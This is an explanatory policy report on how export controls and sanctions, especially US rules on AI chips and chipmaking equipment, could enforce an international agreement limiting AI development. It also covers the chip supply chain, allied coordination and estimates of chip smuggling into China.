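# Export controls and sanctions as enforcement tools for international AI agreements

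## What would an AI agreement need export controls and sanctions for?

Governments use export controls and sanctions to keep particular goods from other states, firms and people, or to put economic pressure on them. Both appear in proposals for an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), because a state could refuse to join, cheat after joining, or leave, and the remaining members would need a way to respond without using force.

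Most of the proposed prohibitions concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they guess the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but whatever the exact timing, the worry is that whoever stops first will lose the lead to those who continue.

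An *export control* is a rule that certain goods, software or technology may leave a country, or reach a given user, only with a government licence. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described Nvidia's H200, an AI processor, as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Nvidia makes faster chips, but Chinese customers cannot legally import them.

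*Sanctions* are restrictions on trade, finance, assets or travel that governments impose on states, firms or people to punish them or change their behaviour. For example, after North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the United Nations Security Council ordered member states to freeze the assets of people and organisations that supported its weapons programme.

Export controls restrict goods based on what they can do and where they will end up, so a licensing officer can block a chip sale even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular target, and the things withheld can be unrelated to the offence. For example, a government can respond to a forbidden training run by freezing bank accounts or refusing visas. A chip embargo can work even if the target government never changes its mind, as long as that government actually goes without chips. An asset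 freeze leaves the chips where they are, so it works only if the government's leaders decide that the programme is not worth the losses. The categories overlap, since a ban on selling chips to a state that broke the agreement is both an export control and a sanction.

### Why chips

An *AI chip* is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Chips are easier to stop at a border than algorithms or trained models because they are physical objects, each with a maker, a price and a delivery address. Researchers can carry algorithms in their heads, and a trained model is a file that can be sent electronically.

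Frontier training also takes a great many chips. Engineers measure the computing used in a training run in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion such operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Inspectors or analysts can compare stocks of different chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

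DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose the chips run at half their top speed on average. The time for the job is then the total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the speed of each and the one-half:

4 × 10^24 ÷ (2,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 4 million seconds

That would take 2,000 H100s about seven weeks. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would need 16 years. At the same price, 2,000 would cost a little over $60 million, excluding buildings and electricity, and a seller or customs service might notice an order of that size.

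Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give inspectors another reason to start from chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because covert sites may be hard to find and engineers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They add that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose consent to inspection matters.

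The case for controlling chips weakens over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, about 75 H100s could do the work of 2,000. Their draft therefore also restricts AI research, which customs offices can't police. Export controls also apply only to new sales, not to chips already sold. Adding many new, monitored chips would make the old ones a small share of the world's total, but wouldn't make them any less useful to a state that had hidden them.

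### From design to data centre

US companies lead in design, the first step in making AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, names Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading US designers. Google has a long partnership with the US firm Broadcom. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to outside customers, while Google and Amazon build them mainly for their own data centres, so foreigners mostly use Google's and Amazon's chips by renting computing power.

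Chip factories need lithography machines to print designs on silicon, and the finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis from Closelook, reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines and that Japan accounts for over 90 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings used in the process. Orders for the machines are large and easy to notice. For example, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*).

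Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, controls about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Three companies share that market. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Prices surge amid supply shortages; DRAM expected to jump 90 per cent* puts SK Hynix's share at 57 per cent, its South Korean rival Samsung's at 22 per cent and the US firm Micron's at 21 per cent. Packaging joins memory and processor into one unit, and the leading method, CoWoS, also belongs to TSMC.

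Memory and packaging may be better to control than fabrication, although TSMC's share of fabrication gets more attention. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. A limit on packaging would therefore fall almost wholly on AI chips, while a limit on advanced fabrication would also affect phones and laptops. A packaging limit would also reduce supply sooner, because chips are packaged about 8 weeks before they ship and fabricated about 16 weeks before.

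Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the finished chips in servers. Operators then install the servers in data centres. US cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest operators. Traditional export controls are less effective at this stage, because a customer abroad can rent a chip that never crosses a border. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this remote access too, AsiaOne reported.

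No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern frontier AI, points out that the US controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A coalition that included all four could make advanced chips very scarce for almost any country outside it. China is the most likely exception, because it is building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", though he was defending the controls when he said so. The controls would be hard to use against the United States, because it designs the chips and its partners make them. A treaty that treats the United States and China as equals would therefore need another way to punish the United States.

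### Deny, punish, reward

An agreement could use export controls and sanctions for three purposes. The most direct is to deny a capability. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if left unsupervised, and members withhold such chips from everyone else. The measure of success is how much computing power outsiders obtain and how long that takes them.

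Members can also punish a violation, or threaten to. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 members. A state that violates it can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face Security Council sanctions, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest trade restrictions on anyone who breaks a limit on AI computing. The threat depends on members being able to quickly find the violation, agree that it was one and accept their own losses from the broken trade. The Institute's draft assumes that a single ASI anywhere is a catastrophe. If so, a penalty imposed after the system exists could only serve as a warning to others.

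The remaining purpose is to reward membership. The NPT offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the same pattern, which would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. The same licensing rule would then both reward members and penalize outsiders, so members would see it as generous and outsiders would see it as hostile. Smuggling would weaken both the reward and the penalty, because a state that can get smuggled chips at a tolerable markup has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for legal ones.

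These purposes can conflict. A state with no legal chip supply can't be punished by cutting off that supply, so further penalties have to target its banks, ordinary trade or travel. And supplying chips to a member as a reward shortens its *breakout time*, the time it would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break a limit. Scher and colleagues openly accept this tradeoff. They write that if members scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still let members keep the chips so that people can go on using present-day AI, which means their design depends heavily on inspection and political will to catch a defector in time.

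### Four kinds of target

A state that never joins an agreement can build what it restricts without breaking a promise, as India, Pakistan and Israel did when they built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Denying such states the relevant goods and technology fits this case best, and Scher and colleagues direct their export controls mainly at non-members. Scher and colleagues would also allow economic sanctions if softer inducements fail to persuade a country to join. Sanctions are harder to defend here, because members would be penalising a government for declining to sign an agreement.

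A member that cheats presents nearly the opposite problem. It has consented to the rules, so other members have good grounds for penalties, but it may already have the chips, perhaps because the agreement gave it access to them. Export controls can block further deliveries, but they do little about a hidden cluster that is already running. Enforcement therefore has to rely more on sanctions, which can begin only after somebody has found the cluster.

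A member that withdraws may be acting within its rights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of when such limits should end, treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as the nearest precedent. Either side could leave that treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty without withdrawing, and accused the United States of non-compliance. North Korea left the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons. A state that left an AI agreement would keep its chips. By the arithmetic above, 2,000 H100s would let it finish a run four times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within seven weeks of leaving, so the other members would have to use sanctions to change its mind during the notice period.

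Domestic law can deal with most private firms, since a member government can fine or close a laboratory on its own soil. Export controls and sanctions are needed when the firm is elsewhere, such as a laboratory that has moved to a country outside the agreement or a trader who resells chips to such a country. Firms are often easier to hurt than states because they need foreign customers, banks and suppliers. They also have a strong motive to escape the rules. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. A binding limit that applied only in some countries would put the firms there in the same position.

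### What can stand in for a record

No binding international limit on AI development existed in early December 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories that June. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, and does not limit how capable a system may be.

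China and the United States have reached limited agreements on AI, but none of the reported terms caps training or chips. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and on keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 1 December, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for limits on how powerful superintelligence can become and Anthropic had asked for development to keep pace with safety measures, though neither company can bind a state.

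The evidence has to come from related cases. US controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, cover the same goods that an AI agreement would restrict, so they are the best test of whether controls can deny a state those goods. They reveal little about whether access to chips can reward states for joining an agreement, because China had no agreement to join and no promise of chips if it did. Sanctions over nuclear programmes and wars show how punishment affects governments that badly want something, though a weapons programme that takes many years gives sanctions more time to work than an AI project might. Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders are the closest test of whether access to goods can persuade states to join and stay, but they mostly involve goods that mattered less to national power than AI chips do.

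## How do the US chip controls work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips. It acts under a US law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and no treaty obliges other countries to follow its rules. BIS can still apply them to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines and software.

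The act lets BIS change its rules without consulting the public first. BIS introduced the present controls this way in October 2022, and some companies asked for longer lead times in future. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Stockpiling would be a bigger problem for governments negotiating an AI agreement, since treaty talks can last for years and buyers would expect restrictions. The governments would probably have to restrict sales before the talks ended.

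### Who needs a licence

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which lists the goods, software and technology that BIS controls. AI chips above certain performance limits have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090, so a seller can't avoid the rules by putting the chips in a server.

The exporter then checks the destination. The strictest treatment applies to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS treats Macau the same way. Since November 2023, the exporter has also had to check where the buyer's parent company is based. For example, it needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Beijing company's data centre in Malaysia, just as it would to send them to Beijing.

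Officials judge each application under a policy that BIS sets in advance. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start without a presumption, and some destinations get a presumption of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the control list. The H200 has always needed a licence for export to China, but since January 2026 exporters have had a realistic chance of getting one.

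BIS can also restrict exports to particular foreign organisations by adding them to the *Entity List*, which means they may receive controlled goods only under licence. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. For many listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary electronics. But the list covers only the organisations it names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. A lobbyist for technology firms warned in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) that American companies could end up "chasing ownership records". BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China.

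The controls also apply to *US persons*, meaning US companies as well as US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. They need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they use no American goods, so an American engineer who repairs a Dutch machine in Shanghai can break US law. Within days of the October 2022 rule, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

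### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

None of this would stop TSMC from making an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. To prevent that, BIS relies on the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan with machines from several countries, including some from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip because it used American equipment to make it, the chip's performance puts it on the control list, and the customer is Chinese. The licence is required even though the chip has never been in the United States and may contain no American parts. BIS used a rule of this kind against Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in October 2022.

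TSMC has strong reasons to comply. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and it can cut a factory off from American machines, spare parts and software. The threat of a cutoff works only on factories that need these supplies, so it would not deter a Chinese factory that learned to make good chips with Chinese equipment alone. An AI agreement that included the main chipmaking countries would depend less on the foreign direct product rule, because each government could control its own factories under its own law.

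A customer can also hide the purpose of a chip design from the factory that makes it. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has approved status or they can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the few companies able to make such chips, which are easier to police than thousands of resellers.

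### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a test that works for any chip from any maker. Its main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

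990 × 16 = 15,840

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its score stays the same (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). Multiplying speed by bit length therefore stops a maker from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format. If formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

The table gives approximate figures for some of the chips that have mattered most in the controls. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, and BIS added a limit on it in 2026.

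| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### Tighter rules, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule covered both AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons.

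A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them legally in China for about a year. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 for most AI work.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a maker could have split a powerful design into several small chips, each under the main limit.

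A lower band also required sellers to China to notify BIS first or get a licence. It began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below this band. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence.

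The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. This makes it weak for training but good for running finished models, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching data from memory. If an AI agreement defined restricted chips by one number, designers could also exploit whatever that number left out, so members would need a quick way to change the definition.

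The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through them. BIS said the rule was meant to make the controls more effective and less burdensome. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

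By December 2024 the United States was also trying to stop China from making its own AI chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the reach of US law over foreign-made goods and added organisations to the Entity List. It also put high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment on the control list. Its stated aim was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI. The memory control depends on the foreign direct product rule because most of the supply comes from South Korea.

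The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule published in January 2025, was much broader. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS wanted to create a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts for approved companies.

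Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Industry and several US partners protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule came closer than any other US measure to the system in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which a country's access to chips depends on its standing with the suppliers. Its failure is only weak evidence against such a treaty, because the rule set quotas for countries that had not agreed to them, while a treaty's members would have agreed to its terms.

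### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it would now need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

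The argument behind the 2022 rule was that powerful AI in China is dangerous and each chip sold adds to the danger. Lutnick argues for selling chips because he is more worried that China will build a chip industry that doesn't need the United States. In his view, a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. The H20 decision was a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips that were worth buying but well behind the best.

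The H200 is much closer to the best chips than the H20 is. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved exports to China of the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,840, more than three times the main 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's score. AMD's MI325X is below the new TPP limit by less than 100 points, while Nvidia's B200 is far above it.

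BIS justified the change by the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. The conditions are meant to keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States and to protect American buyers:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
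- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, which means that chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

These conditions would be useful in an AI agreement that supplied chips to its members. The laboratory test can show that a shipment contains the licensed chips, and the cap limits one country's stock relative to another's. Neither shows what the buyer does with the chips after delivery.

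BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The trade that followed seems to have been small. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

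### Chinese companies outside China

The January 2026 change kept BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted H200s in other countries. But it was unclear whether BIS was enforcing any licence requirement at all for some of these sales.

The Diffusion Rule caused confusion about the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents. That requirement had been a separate provision, but the rule moved part of it into a new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then said it would not enforce. Some exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, stated that it did, wherever the Chinese-owned company was. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published in June, confirmed that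 the requirement covered servers and other goods containing the chips.

The stated aim was to clarify an existing rule, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes a gap that the administration had left open for a year, and reports that nobody could say how many chips had passed through it. BIS did not ask data centres to switch off the chips they already had. A treaty body that dropped one rule before agreeing on its replacement could lose track of chips in the same way.

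Chinese companies could also rent chips. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Remote access therefore remained largely outside the controls. A company in Shanghai could lawfully train a model on H100s in Malaysia, even though shipping those chips to the company would have required a licence.

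BIS narrowed this gap with a rule announced in mid-November 2026 and effective from 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Its title and text call AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had told US agencies to use that as the new official name. The rule does not concern artificial superintelligence in particular.

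Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed (D:5) country or Macau. Some press accounts, including Johnson's, wrongly describe this as a limit on data centres in those countries. Officials review applications case by case. Online shops and social media companies may rent chips for commercial recommendation systems without a licence.

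The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's score gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

A data centre can rent out about 758 H100s, or about 333 of the faster B200s, to companies from the restricted countries before the requirement applies. Running at half their top speed, 758 H100s would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The US threshold may slow a company that wants to build a frontier model, but it would be too loose to enforce a prohibition as strict as the treaty's.

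The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that work together over a network. A customer could therefore have several separate sites that each stay below it. If the customer spread one training run across them, they would presumably count as one group, but it could use them separately to run finished models.

The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence at that point. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so the courts may have to decide how far the old exemption went.

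Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of *diversion*, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user through intermediaries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The same rule gives chip factories fewer ways to clear a suspicious design and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

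BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. This resembles *secondary sanctions*, which penalise third parties in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned target. An AI agreement would need to address the same problem, since a country could follow the rules itself while its data centres served a state that did not.

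### Bringing the allies along

The United States most needs its allies' help in controlling chipmaking equipment. American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but so do the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. If only American companies had to stop selling to China, their foreign rivals could take the orders. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that acting alone could put US companies at a disadvantage.

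The Netherlands had been under US pressure for years, and in 2019 it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. ASML has never delivered one there. The October 2022 rule did not fully cover the next best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can also make fairly advanced chips. In January 2023 US, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines that September. Neither government named China as the target.

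BIS went further in October 2023, claiming authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took back the licensing decisions by putting those machines under its own system. When BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule for equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had comparable controls. Both governments could expect to keep control of their own exports as long as their restrictions roughly matched what Washington wanted.

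Supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, think this has left too much equipment on sale. The bill would restrict sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron equipment to China and give partner countries 150 days to align their rules, according to Faisal. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that the weaker version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

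IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch government promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. The government also sent its trade minister to Washington in the second week of December. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. The Dutch also object on principle, because they think the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

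Money and sovereignty would both come up in negotiations over an AI agreement. A treaty could meet the sovereignty objection by giving the Netherlands a vote on the rules. The treaty would not replace ASML's lost sales, so members might have to share that cost if they wanted the controls to last.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) to China for 18 months, give Congress new powers over chip exports, and require companies to track their chips. The tracking requirement gained support after a smuggling scandal. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within days. The Senate would have to pass the same text before it could go to the president.

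## How do restricted chips still reach China?

Chinese AI developers get around the US controls in three main ways. Some buy chips smuggled into China through other countries. Some rent chips in foreign data centres and use them remotely. Others train their models on the answers of stronger American models, so they need fewer chips to reach the same capability. Smuggling breaks US law. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and training on a model's answers usually breaks only the provider's terms of service.

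### Diversion through third countries

Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres. A chip can therefore change hands several times after it leaves Nvidia, and any of the later owners may divert it.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two large-scale smuggling routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and re-export them to China. In the other, a real cloud company in a third country orders in bulk from a server maker and sends part of the order on to China. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data centre to show inspectors and a plausible need for thousands of chips. Smugglers can sell the chips openly in China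 because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. The owner faced up to ten years in prison. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites the plea deal as the source for its figure of 1,776 H100s that reached China.

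The Supermicro case is far larger. By April 2026 US prosecutors had indicted several of the company's employees and arrested an executive, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. They gave a firm figure for only part of this, $510 million worth that they said reached China in April and May 2025. The charges were still unproven when Epoch AI described the case.

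In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Singapore has said it does not enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls", according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its police can act only if someone has broken Singaporean law, for example by lying to a supplier about where the servers will go. Investigations there and in Malaysia widened in November 2026, when a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

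Huawei may also have used front companies to deceive the chipmaker TSMC. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, repeats an allegation that Huawei got more than 2 million chips this way. If the allegation is true, this leak was bigger than any known smuggling case, though Huawei's chips were much weaker than Nvidia's best.

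### Estimating the number of chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers extrapolated from known cases by choosing plausible ranges for quantities such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then running the calculation many times with different values. If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

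Epoch AI estimated in two separate ways how many chips were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. One estimate starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The researchers reduced this total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Their middle assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

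The other calculation starts from the Chinese market, multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year and adding an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. It gave 700,000. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers' sales largely from CNAS, and an estimate of 452,000 by the newsletter ChinaTalk also builds on CNAS's work. The other part of the calculation uses documented chips, about nine-tenths of which come from two unproven cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed. It also assumes that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides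 to chip smuggling.

### Mismatched customs records

*No Red Flags*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. It also infers from public trade data that at least about $11 billion worth arrived in 2026.

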